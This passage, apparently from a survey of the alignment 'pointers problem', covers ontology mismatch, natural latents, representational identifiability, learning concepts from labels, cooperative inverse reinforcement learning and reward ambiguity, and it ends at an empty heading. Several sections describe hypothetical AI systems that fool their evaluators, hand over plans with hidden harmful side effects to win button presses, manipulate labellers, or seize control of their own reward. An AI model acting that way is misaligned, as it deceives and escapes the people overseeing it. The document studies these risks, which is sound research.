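Demski's main example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes poor sleep, low mood and withdrawal from friends. Many psychologists instead think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, as when poor sleep lowers someone's mood and the low mood keeps her awake. The question of whether a patient is still depressed after every symptom has gone makes sense only on the first view.

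People may adopt the hidden variable only because it simplifies their model, but they then come to care about the variable itself. Suppose they want to eliminate depression but cannot keep the full network of symptoms in mind, and an AI understands the network in detail but has no variable for depression.

An AI trying to help could easily make two mistakes. It could make people's belief the target and try to convince them that depression is gone, or it could adopt their cruder model and lose the knowledge that made it useful. Wentworth treats the task as translation. The AI looks for whatever in its own model best matches "depression" and works on that. Demski thinks this is nearly right. If there is no good translation, though, he would want the AI to recognise the failure instead of acting on the best match. He also asks why the people being helped should want a translation at all.

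They care whether the AI keeps track of depression. They can form beliefs about this, including whether the AI is likely to be deceiving them, by watching its results and examining its design. Demski's criterion is that, according to their own model, the AI's estimate of the variable should correlate robustly with the variable's true value. Correlation with their own estimate isn't enough, because the AI could achieve that by fooling them.

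The criterion allows people to trust the AI more than themselves. Suppose a woman thinks that she judges correctly whether a friend is depressed 70% of the time and that the AI does so 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and she had no prior leaning either way, then when they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

By her own standards, she should accept its verdict. An AI she had trained to agree with her would be right only 70% of the time. Demski compares accepting the verdict to trusting a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, even if one can't follow the theory.

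The criterion is clearly better than either matching people's opinions or translating their words, but it can only be as good as people's judgement of who knows best. If they trust a quack, a system that copies the quack will satisfy the criterion. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective. Since a hidden variable may not objectively exist, he thinks it is up to the people who use it to say what would count as tracking it better. They might also give up the variable and judge the AI's plans in some other way.

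### Ghosts again

The ghost example puzzled some of Wentworth's readers, who thought that if there are no ghosts, an AI can leave them out of its plans. Demski responded with a harder version, in which you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors. This is why you are honest, work hard and don't murder your relatives, but then you learn that there are no ghosts.

Even this isn't a problem if the AI can predict how your values would change and you would endorse the change. But in Demski's final version, you wouldn't trust your own reaction. You might keep your values and drop the explanation. You might drop everything you had justified by ghosts and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you might try to work out which values you would have had anyway and which your belief in ghosts had distorted. An AI that simply predicted your reaction would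 be treating a moment of confusion as your considered view.

One commenter replied that most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so she would go on protecting her family. That is probably true of ghosts, but a person's values could depend more on some other mistaken concept. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Jozdien (2024) imagines meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A plain "no" might lead him to conclude that he can treat animals however he likes. A more helpful answer would explain that he probably cares about something other than souls, such as whether animals can fare well or badly, though Jozdien doubts that he would stay to hear it.

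### Does understanding English solve the problem?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a very capable AI will understand what people mean by their words and what a wiser version of them would want those words to refer to. People could then find the right variable in its model by describing it in an English sentence. They would still have to get the AI to care about that variable, but Ngo regarded this as a separate problem of motivation.

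Wentworth answered that the AI has to do what people mean, not just know it. Suppose training has given an AI the goal of getting someone to press a button as often as possible, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may understand her request perfectly and still give her a design with harmful side effects that she won't notice until she has pressed the button.

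Ngo replied with two thought experiments about aliens. In the first, a person and an alien talk until they fully agree on what human happiness is, but the alien might still not care about it. Ngo thought it would be odd to give this indifference the same name as the difficulty about ghosts. In the second, different aliens adopt a person's goals by different routes. One obeys any command it understands, another needs rewards, a third needs brain surgery and a fourth needs thousands of years of selective breeding. If a pointer is whatever gets the alien to do what the person means, it could be a sentence, a set of examples, a cluster of neurons or a breeding programme. Ngo concluded that Wentworth's "pointer" was coming to mean a whole plan for making an AI safe.

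Wentworth said that in all four cases the task is to make sure the command, rewards, surgery or breeding picks out what the person wants and nothing else. He was willing to assume that someone else would find a way to make an AI follow a specification, and asked what the specification should be.

Given that concession, much of the disagreement is about where to draw a line. Ngo's problem of motivation is the question of control. Wentworth's example, like the strawberry labeller's button, is a failure of selection. The presses don't single out safe power plants, however well the AI understands the phrase. Ngo's argument is strongest for a system that already treats people's words as its instructions. Even such a system must decide what to do about a word like "ghost", and knowing how people use the word doesn't settle that.

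### Whose beliefs should the AI use?

Demski raised another objection in a comment on the same post. Suppose an AI has a person's exact utility function but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese. Its plans for the moon may look terrible to her, and she has no reason to trust them. He concluded that the AI should learn her prior, the probabilities she assigns to hypotheses before seeing the evidence, as well as her utility function. He argued that this wouldn't waste the AI's knowledge, because if her prior and the evidence give her reason to trust the AI's model, an AI that reasons from her prior will trust it too.

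One worry is that people's beliefs are full of mistakes. Demski answers that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection. This standard seems right, but it brings back the problem of amplified values, because someone has to say what counts as good reflection.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, formalized this idea in her review of *The Pointers Problem*. She points out that people learn, so their values have to make sense under many hypotheses about the world. She starts with a deliberately vague *ontological model*, which has a set of states S₀ and a reward function r that assigns a number to each state. For each state and action, the model gives a range of probabilities for what happens next. Each detailed hypothesis in the person's prior has its own set of states S and an interpretation map ι from S to S₀. The hypothesis's predictions must stay within the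 range the model allows. The reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

In De Blanc's corridor, for example, the vague model could have just two states, "at the right-hand end" with reward 1 and "elsewhere" with reward 0, and leave open how likely a step to the right is to reach the end. The four-square and five-square hypotheses would each map their last square to "at the right-hand end" and their other squares to "elsewhere". An agent that switches from four squares to five has no ontological crisis, because its goal already applied to both. Kosoy's agent has a translation for every hypothesis it can consider, whereas De Blanc's has to look for one after its model changes. The drawback is that the vague model never changes, so if it required ghosts to exist, the agent could never consider a hypothesis without them.

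Kosoy also explains how an AI with the same prior as its user could outperform the user. The AI can have different sensors and ways of acting, and she counts access to a programmable computer among these because it effectively lets the AI consider more hypotheses. She leaves open what such an agent could be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations but assign different rewards.

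*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a related idea to the feedback that people give AI systems. Lang and Forré propose interpreting an evaluator's feedback by modelling what she believes the system did. For example, if she praises a program because she wrongly believes that the AI tested it, her praise is evidence that she values testing.

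De Blanc's and Kosoy's approaches both require a map from a more accurate model back to the one in which a person's values make sense. Demski doubted that there is a general way to find such maps. Wentworth thought there probably is, if the method can report an error in cases like ghosts instead of returning a wrong match. In his later work on natural latents, he tries to establish when two models must share a variable.

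## When two models that predict alike must share a concept

Two models can give the same probability to every possible observation and still explain the observations with different latent variables. This is a precise counterpart of Quine's indeterminacy, and small examples are easy to build.

Suppose a left and a right sensor inspect each strawberry on a conveyor belt. Each reports "ripe" for half the berries, and they agree about 90% of the time. Alice's model has a latent variable for the berry's ripeness. In her model, half the berries are ripe, and each sensor independently misreads about 5.3% of them. Bob's model has no variable for ripeness. He thinks a wire carries the left sensor's report to the right sensor, which repeats it with one error in ten. Both models predict two reports of "ripe" 45% of the time, two reports of "unripe" 45% of the time, and each kind of disagreement 5% of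 the time.

No record of readings could favour either model. Covering the left sensor would favour one of them, because only Bob expects that to affect the right sensor, but he and Alice would then be predicting a new kind of observation. A designer who wanted to make ripeness a robot's goal could find a variable for it in Alice's model but not in Bob's.

### What networks with the same outputs have in common

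In machine learning, a network's internal representation is *identifiable* if training on unlimited data would always produce the same one, apart from some simple transformation. The best-understood results cover the last layer of language models and many image classifiers. Such a network turns an input x into a list of m numbers, f(x). It also has a list of m numbers, g(y), for each possible output y, such as a possible next word. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

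If two networks of this kind give the same probabilities, a single matrix A turns one network's representations into the other's, so that f(x) = A f′(x) for every input. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proof. For a fixed reference output y₀, f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) is the logarithm of the ratio of y's probability to y₀'s, so it must be the same in both networks for every y. This gives linear equations for f(x), which have a single solution if m of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. A is invertible if m of the representations f(x) are linearly independent too. Language models meet these conditions easily because they have far more than m possible outputs (about 50,000 in GPT-2).

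The matrix can mix the numbers, so the third number in one network may not mean the same thing as the third number in the other. But if a researcher can compute a property from one network's numbers with a linear formula, they can compute it from the other network's numbers with another linear formula.

Separately trained networks never match exactly, so it matters whether similar predictions are enough to guarantee similar representations. The usual measure of similarity between predictions is the KL divergence, which compares the logarithms of two models' probabilities and weights each outcome by how likely it is. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can be as close as you like by this measure while their representations are far from linearly related. They start with a network whose representations form one cluster per label, then build another by rearranging the clusters along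 with the matching lists g(y). Both networks give almost all the probability to the same label, but they rank different wrong labels second. Scaling up the numbers in each g(y) pushes the wrong labels' probabilities towards zero without moving the clusters. In a simulation, increasing the lists' length as vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a score that equals 1 for linearly related representations stayed at about 0.001.

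Classifiers trained on small photographs also learned different representations in different training runs. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks performed about equally well, but their representations scored only 0.55 for linear similarity. Each network represented an image with just two numbers, and the KL divergence between their predictions was above 1. This shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but it doesn't show that networks with nearly the same predictions can.

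The improbable labels matter when one network learns from another's outputs. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher network to recognise 33 kinds of bird and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. They then trained student networks to match only the teacher's probabilities for the kinds of bird, and tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attributes from each student's representation.

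| Network | Kind of bird correct | Attribute correct |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained to minimise KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained to match log-probabilities | 92% | 75% |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right. The student trained on KL divergence therefore labelled birds as well as its teacher but lost the teacher's attributes, at least in a form a linear classifier could recover. Matching log-probabilities gives every label equal weight, however improbable, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a close enough match in log-probabilities does guarantee linear similarity. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of equal weighting, because the students trained on log-probabilities also ended up closer to the teacher by KL divergence.

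A small KL divergence does limit the mismatch in log-probabilities if every output always has a probability of at least τ. But the limit on the squared mismatch is the divergence multiplied by 4(ln τ)²/τ. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is more than 23 million.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to earlier layers. If two networks have the same outputs, and the layers after a certain point barely stretch or shrink small distances, their representations at that point differ only by some combination of rotation, reflection and shift, plus a small error.

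Nelson and colleagues also distinguish a representation that retraining reproduces from one that matches the variables that generated the data. Every training run might learn "red thing of this shape", for example. A network trained on microscope images may reliably represent differences between laboratories as well as between cells. To prove that a network recovers the true variables, they need assumptions about the world, including that those variables are independent of one another.

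### Alice's guarantee

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how a model is built. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as photographs of the same fruit from two sides. Their models must meet two conditions.

- *Agreement on observables.* Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else.
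- *Mediation.* Each person's latent variable fully explains how the observables are related. Once someone knows the latent, learning X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂.

Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure of this exactly when her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

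Redundancy is enough because of a theorem they call "mediator determines redund", where a redund is any variable that meets the redundancy condition. Suppose that Alice's latent is the answer to a yes-or-no question. She can work out the answer from X₁ or from X₂, and the two calculations always agree. Now fix the value of Bob's latent. Since it mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are the two calculations. If each comes out "yes" with probability p, they agree with probability

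p² + (1 − p)².

This must equal 1, so p is either 0 or 1. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's answer. The same reasoning works for questions with more than two answers.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. If Alice's latent has to be a function of any latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well.

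This guarantees translation only from Bob's latent to Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, then hers also determines his, by the same argument with the names swapped. The two latents then carry the same information and can differ only in how their values are labelled.

### Two small cases

Let X₁ = (A, B₁) and X₂ = (A, B₂), where A, B₁ and B₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the photographs, A could indicate whether the fruit is a strawberry, and B₁ and B₂ whether the flash went off for the first and second photograph.

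| Latent | Does it mediate? | Does X₁ determine it? | Does X₂ determine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| (A, B₁) | yes | yes | no |
| (A, B₁, B₂) | yes | no | no |
| B₁ | no | yes | no |
| A constant | no | yes | yes |

Only A is natural. If Alice uses A and Bob uses (A, B₁), Bob can work out Alice's latent by ignoring the flash, but Alice can't work out Bob's, because knowing that the fruit is a strawberry leaves the chance of a flash at one half.

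The two ripeness sensors have no exact natural latent. To meet the redundancy condition, a latent must always equal both a function f₁ of the left reading and a function f₂ of the right reading. But when the right sensor reads "ripe", the left one can read either "ripe" or "unripe". So f₁("ripe") and f₁("unripe") must both equal f₂("ripe"), which makes the latent a constant. A constant can't explain why the sensors usually agree, so it doesn't mediate.

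### When the conditions hold only roughly

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also works with approximations. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Bob's latent is known, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty that either observable alone leaves about Alice's latent. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's is at most

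ε_med + 2ε_red.

The redundancy error counts twice because it can arise separately for each observable.

In the sensor example, a single reading leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about ripeness. Even if Bob's latent mediates perfectly, the bound is 0.60 bits, which is loose for a one-bit variable. If each observable instead combined nine such sensors with independent errors, the majority reading in each observable would be wrong about once in 23,000 berries, and the bound would fall below 0.002 bits. A concept is therefore easier to share if it leaves many separate signs, as a strawberry's taste, seeds and leaves each help identify it.

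The temperature of a gas is an extreme case of this. Any moderately large chunk of gas in a sealed container contains enough molecules to give a precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed states of chunks far enough apart are nearly independent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent, though they don't calculate the error.

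They do calculate it for an example with coins. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since the flips are independent once the bias is known. The winning side is approximately redundant, since it will usually be the same in both batches unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Averaged over all possible biases, one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winning side in the other. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits. But the winning side doesn't determine the bias, since heads would almost certainly win with a bias of either 0.6 or 0.9.

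### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but observations often share information in layers. All the strawberries in a shop have something in common, those from one farm share more, and each has its own bruises. In Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025), a model has a separate latent for each group of observables, which holds the information relevant to exactly that group. The latents relevant to an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it.

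*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains how to score such a model. The score for a set of observables is the sum of the information in each latent that contributes to at least one of them. This score can't be less than the information in the observables themselves, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set. With the two photographs, the scores in bits are as follows.

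| Arrangement | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | X₁ and X₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A shared, B₁ only for X₁, B₂ only for X₂ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A and B₁ shared, B₂ only for X₂ | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B₁ and B₂ all shared | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each arrangement reproduces both photographs using three bits. They differ only when someone wants to describe just one photograph. If B₁ is in the shared latent, a description of the second photograph includes a useless fact about the flash in the first.

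In a perfect condensation, the latent for any group of observables can be bundled with the latents for all larger groups that include that group. Eisenstat proved that, for two perfect condensations of the same observables, each such bundle in one determines the corresponding bundle in the other. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which each model has one latent for all the observables and no latents between it and the individual details.

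Perfect condensations are rare because each observable has to reveal every latent that contributes to it. The summary illustrates this with 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. A single point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is. In such cases, some information about one concept ends up in neighbouring ones. In Eisenstat's more general theorem, a slightly larger bundle from one model nearly determines a concept in the other.

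Demski argues in *Condensation and Relevance* that condensation lets a mind answer a typical question by looking up a small part of what it knows, whereas ordinary compression mixes everything together. Wentworth and Lorell similarly expect a system with limited internal bandwidth to pass along no more than the natural latent, because any other mediator contains at least as much information. These are good reasons to expect useful systems to develop such variables, but they don't prove that training a neural network will produce them.

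### Do people and machines meet the conditions?

People and AI systems don't make the same predictions, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂, which could be a small part of what each model covers. A lemma in their appendix implies that small disagreements are tolerable too. If Bob's latent mediates exactly in his own model, and his predictions about the observables differ from Alice's by a KL divergence of δ bits, then ε_med is at most δ. KL divergence is good enough here, unlike in the results about networks, because the theorem guarantees only that some function, not necessarily a linear one, connects the two latents.

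Even so, δ can easily be too large. Photographs contain a lot of detail, and two good models of them might differ by several bits over shadows and leaf textures. Whether the fruit is a strawberry carries at most one bit of information, so the bound would guarantee nothing about it. The models would agree more easily on cruder observables, such as a few words describing the fruit's colour and taste.

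Someone also has to decide how to divide what Alice and Bob observe into X₁ and X₂. The four bits in the two photographs are A, B₁, A again and B₂. If one observable held both copies of A and the other held B₁ and B₂, the observables would be independent and only a constant would be natural. Condensation depends on this choice too, because it sorts latents by which observables they contribute to.

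The choice of X₁ and X₂ can even favour a rival concept. Suppose they are a labeller's verdicts on the same object on Monday and Tuesday, and she never changes her mind. The natural latent is then her opinion, including her mistakes about plastic strawberries. If X₁ and X₂ are instead genetic tests on two parts of the object, the natural latent is the species that both tests reveal. Alice and Bob would share a concept in either case, but the designers meant only one of the two.

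Many concepts may have no natural latent under any sensible division. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post of June 2026, criticises work on natural latents for relying on a few examples, such as gases and dogs, and for tying the mathematics to them too loosely. It proposes a more varied list:

- balls in general, and a particular ball called Bluey
- oranges
- a gas in a container
- dogs in general, and a particular dog called Fido
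- monogamy
- consciousness

The post doesn't yet construct latents for any of these. It points out that researchers on natural latents rarely discuss concepts like friendship, loyalty or goodness, although these are closer to what people want an AI system to care about.

A commenter suggested adding "chair". Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats look very different, but we group them together because one person can sit on each. Chairs would probably fail the redundancy condition if the observables were their parts, since a wooden leg could belong to a table. They would do better if the observables were occasions when people used the object, because seeing someone sit on it once is good evidence that others will. "Chair" may therefore be a natural latent for a system that observes people, but not for one that observes only furniture.

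Another suggestion was "honesty". An ant trap deceives ants, but hardly anyone would call the person who set it dishonest. One commenter argued that the word includes a moral judgement, so an ambush in war is at most a borderline case of dishonesty. An AI system could have an excellent latent for deception and still disagree with people about what counts as dishonest, unless it also had to predict what people would say.

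Finally, a translation can exist without anyone knowing what it is. Finding it is manageable if both latents are natural. If each has five values, for example, there are 5! = 120 ways to pair them, but Alice and Bob can find the right one by comparing their answers on one example of each value.

The one-way guarantee is much less useful in practice. Bob's latent might be all of X₁, or even an encrypted copy of it. "Strawberry" would then be a function of that latent, but only in the way that it is a function of the pixels in a photograph. Finding the function would be at least as hard as building a strawberry classifier from scratch. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when natural latents make translation possible in principle, agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world.

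## Learning a concept from examples

If two agents already share a concept, one can use a few examples to show the other which concept it means. Many proposals for teaching AI systems what people want rely on this. The system first learns about the world on its own, and its designers then use examples to indicate which of its concepts they mean.

### A learner in three parts

Steiner analysed a simple design of this kind, which he took from Demski. It has three parts:

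1. A world model learns from unlabelled observations and predicts what will happen.
2. A classifier takes a few labelled examples of good behaviour, described in the world model's terms, and learns to sort good sequences of events from bad ones.
3. A planner chooses the actions that the world model predicts will lead to events the classifier confidently rates as good.

Suppose designers want such a system to produce strawberries. It might first watch farms, shops and kitchens for months without any labels. The designers then show it thirty scenes and mark the ones that contain strawberries. Thirty labels would be far too few to teach a system what fruit is, but this system only has to find which of its existing concepts fits them.

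*Communicating concepts in value learning* suggests a further advantage. If the system stores the examples themselves, and not just a rule drawn from them, it can return to them whenever its understanding of the world changes. After learning genetics, for example, it could go back to the thirty scenes and look for genetic features that the plants share. That would help with the ontological crises that de Blanc described.

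The design works only as well as its classifier, because the planner, as an optimiser, will exploit any difference between the learned concept and the intended one, including in cases unlike any of the examples.

### Horses and potassium-40

Some concepts are much easier to convey by example than others. Steiner imagines teaching an ancient Roman the concepts of a horse and of potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium. With some gestures and broken Latin, you could get him to sort horses from other things. The word "equus" carries only a dozen or so bits of information, although a program that recognises horses might be very long. Potassium-40 is physically much simpler than a horse, but the Roman would have to learn a great deal about the world before he could recognise it in a range of settings. A description of it in words he knew would be many times longer than "equus".

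The relevant code length is the concept's length in the listener's own encoding. A 12-bit code can single out one entry in a list of 2¹² = 4,096. The Roman already has horses on his list, so the teacher only has to indicate which entry she means. Twelve yes-or-no labels would be enough in the best case, where each rules out half of the remaining entries. Potassium-40 isn't on his list, so she has to help him build the concept first.

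Steiner wanted AI systems to resemble the Roman, with short codes for concepts obvious to people and long codes for concepts alien to them. Such a system would need few examples to learn the concept "strawberry".

### Why the labellers overtake the strawberry

Even a perfectly human-like encoding isn't enough for a learner to get the intended concept from labelled examples, because the labelling process still explains the labels best, and a learner with enough data will learn that process instead.

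An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that "strawberry" takes 12 bits in the system's encoding and "what the labellers would mark" takes 20. The learner selects the hypothesis with the smallest total, which is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to record the labels given that hypothesis. Suppose also that the labellers are wrong in 1% of cases and that their errors are predictable. For instance, they always mark a certain kind of wax strawberry.

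A learner that uses "strawberry" has to allow for mistakes. If it expects them 1% of the time, a correct label costs log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits to record, and a mistaken one costs log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits. The average cost per label is

0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081 bits.

"What the labellers would mark" predicts every label, including the mistakes, so recording the labels takes no extra bits. It starts 8 bits behind but gains 0.081 bits per label, so it catches up after about 99 labels (8 ÷ 0.081).

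| Number of labels | Total for "strawberry" | Total for "what the labellers would mark" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 bits | 20 bits |
| 50 | 16.0 bits | 20 bits |
| 99 | 20.0 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 92.8 bits | 20 bits |

These are averages. In any one run, the second mistake settles the matter, because two mistakes cost over 13 bits.

More careful labelling delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If the labellers were wrong in only 0.1% of cases, "strawberry" would keep its lead for about 700 labels. Only predictable mistakes cause the change. If the labellers made mistakes at random, both hypotheses would need the same number of bits to record them, and "strawberry" would keep its lead indefinitely.

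The three-part learner has some protection, since it needs only a few labels and "strawberry" is still ahead after thirty labels. But this depends on the 8-bit lead, which I chose for the example. With a one-bit lead, about 12 labels would reverse the order.

The rival concept, which is whatever people would label as an example, also can't replace the intended one until the system can predict people's mistakes. Steiner drew the odd conclusion that designers don't want the system to predict their labels too well. Researchers who try to get honest answers out of a trained model face the same problem, because training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model knows, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

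### Reading labels as communication

The learner in this example treats labels as data to predict. Steiner thought this was the wrong game for it to play, and looked for a better one in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system watches someone act, assumes that she acts well by her own standards, and infers what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this to teach a robot. First, a robot that watches a person make her morning coffee should not end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, the most efficient way to make coffee is a poor way to teach someone else to make it, since a teacher would also point out where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot gets too hot.

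In *cooperative* inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot play a game together. Both receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts only with probabilities for its possible values. Because her reward is also the robot's reward, the robot gains by finding out what she wants and she gains by teaching it.

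Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a paperclip is worth θ to a human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and a mixed pair is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if the robot weren't watching. But the robot would then conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes a mixed pair instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best joint strategy, she makes a mixed pair whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

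They also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task, in which a program playing the human's role steered a robot around a grid. The robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. In one condition, the program went to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was but little else. In another, it chose a route to show the robot which areas were good. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after the instructive route. Later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the human is rational and solved larger versions of the game.

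In the strawberry case, labellers who show the system real strawberries and no plastic ones are making a move in a game. The system can take this as a hint that plastic ones don't count, even if it knows that a good plastic one would fool the labellers. Like the learner that Grice's account suggests, it can also attribute a mistaken label to the labeller's error. "She wants strawberries, and wax ones fool her" predicts the same labels as "what the labellers would mark", so further labels of the same kind no longer favour the second, wrong goal.

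Steiner then found an obstacle. The game is defined mathematically with the human's actions already specified, but a real system receives pixels and button presses and has to work out who or what is sending the message. It might identify the other player as the woman with the button, or as the whole labelling process, which also behaves as if it had a goal of getting certain things marked, including wax strawberries. Designers want the system to treat the woman as the other player, but as Steiner put it, "doing that specification is itself a reference".

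His objection shows that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can't be a complete account of how a system comes to refer to the right thing. The method could still make the task smaller, because if designers managed to specify one person to the system, they could use her to teach it any number of concepts. The system would still need to distinguish what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

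### Behaviour and simplicity don't reveal what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this task in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes her skills, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour π when p(R) = π.

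Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every kind of behaviour. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given behaviour, π. A labeller who marks both real strawberries and good wax ones therefore fits all of the following descriptions.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To mark only real strawberries | She tries to, but good wax ones fool her |
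| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 to her | She marks whatever she does in fact mark |
| To mark exactly what she does in fact mark | She always takes the best action |
| To avoid marking what she does in fact mark | She always takes the worst action |
| The exact opposite of the first goal | She acts as the first labeller would, by reversing her own goal first |

More observation wouldn't help, because in the argument the learner already knows how she would behave in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring simple hypotheses, makes things worse, since a short program can construct the second, third and fourth descriptions from her behaviour alone. The fifth differs from the first by little more than two minus signs, so the learner can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

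The first, sensible description is probably longer, because it has to cover how each of her biases works. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A full description of that bias would have to include its size and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A description that fits such judgements therefore contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

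This last step is less certain than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and admit that the length of a description depends on the language, as it did with "grue". The problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, though it arises only in a language that can express such a reversal briefly.

People regularly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too. Human writing contains many of them, in remarks like "he only said that because he was tired", and a system can learn from that writing. But treating such remarks as evidence of what a person really wants is itself a normative assumption, so someone has to build in at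 least one.

There may also be no single thing that is a person's values. When Steiner tried to model people using their associations, rules of thumb and verbal reasoning, the models became too fine-grained to include "the values" as a basic object.

### Does reward settle the matter?

Designers can send a system a reward whenever things go well, instead of leaving it to infer goals from behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that such rewards are ambiguous in the same way. If an agent learns from a large reward that something about the world satisfied us, it may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied us, and "no observation can refute that".

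No observation can contradict the rival hypothesis, because a reward never arrives without being sent. If the agent tested it by getting someone to send a reward when there were no strawberries, the reward would arrive, as the hypothesis predicts. In terms of code lengths, only a longer starting code can count against the hypothesis. An advanced agent that accepted it would have a reason to take control of its own reward, which people call *wireheading*.

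The argument depends on assumptions about the agent. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that don't meet those assumptions. Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs, such as agents that consider only the near future, imitate people or avoid risks, and have concerns about each.

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes an agent that judges plans with its current utility function instead of predicting what reward it will get. It gains nothing by tampering with that function, because a plan to tamper also has to score well under the current one. The three-part learner can work this way, with its current classifier scoring every plan. But that classifier may already have learned "what the labellers would mark", in which case the agent still has a reason to manipulate the labellers.

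Another reply is that training an agent with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want them. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains that if training only strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, any goal the agent ends up with may or may not match the reward function. The researcher Vladimir Mikulik summed this up as "Utility ≠ Reward". Experiments support this reply, but they offer little reassurance about the goals that agents learn instead.

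### The coin at the end of the level

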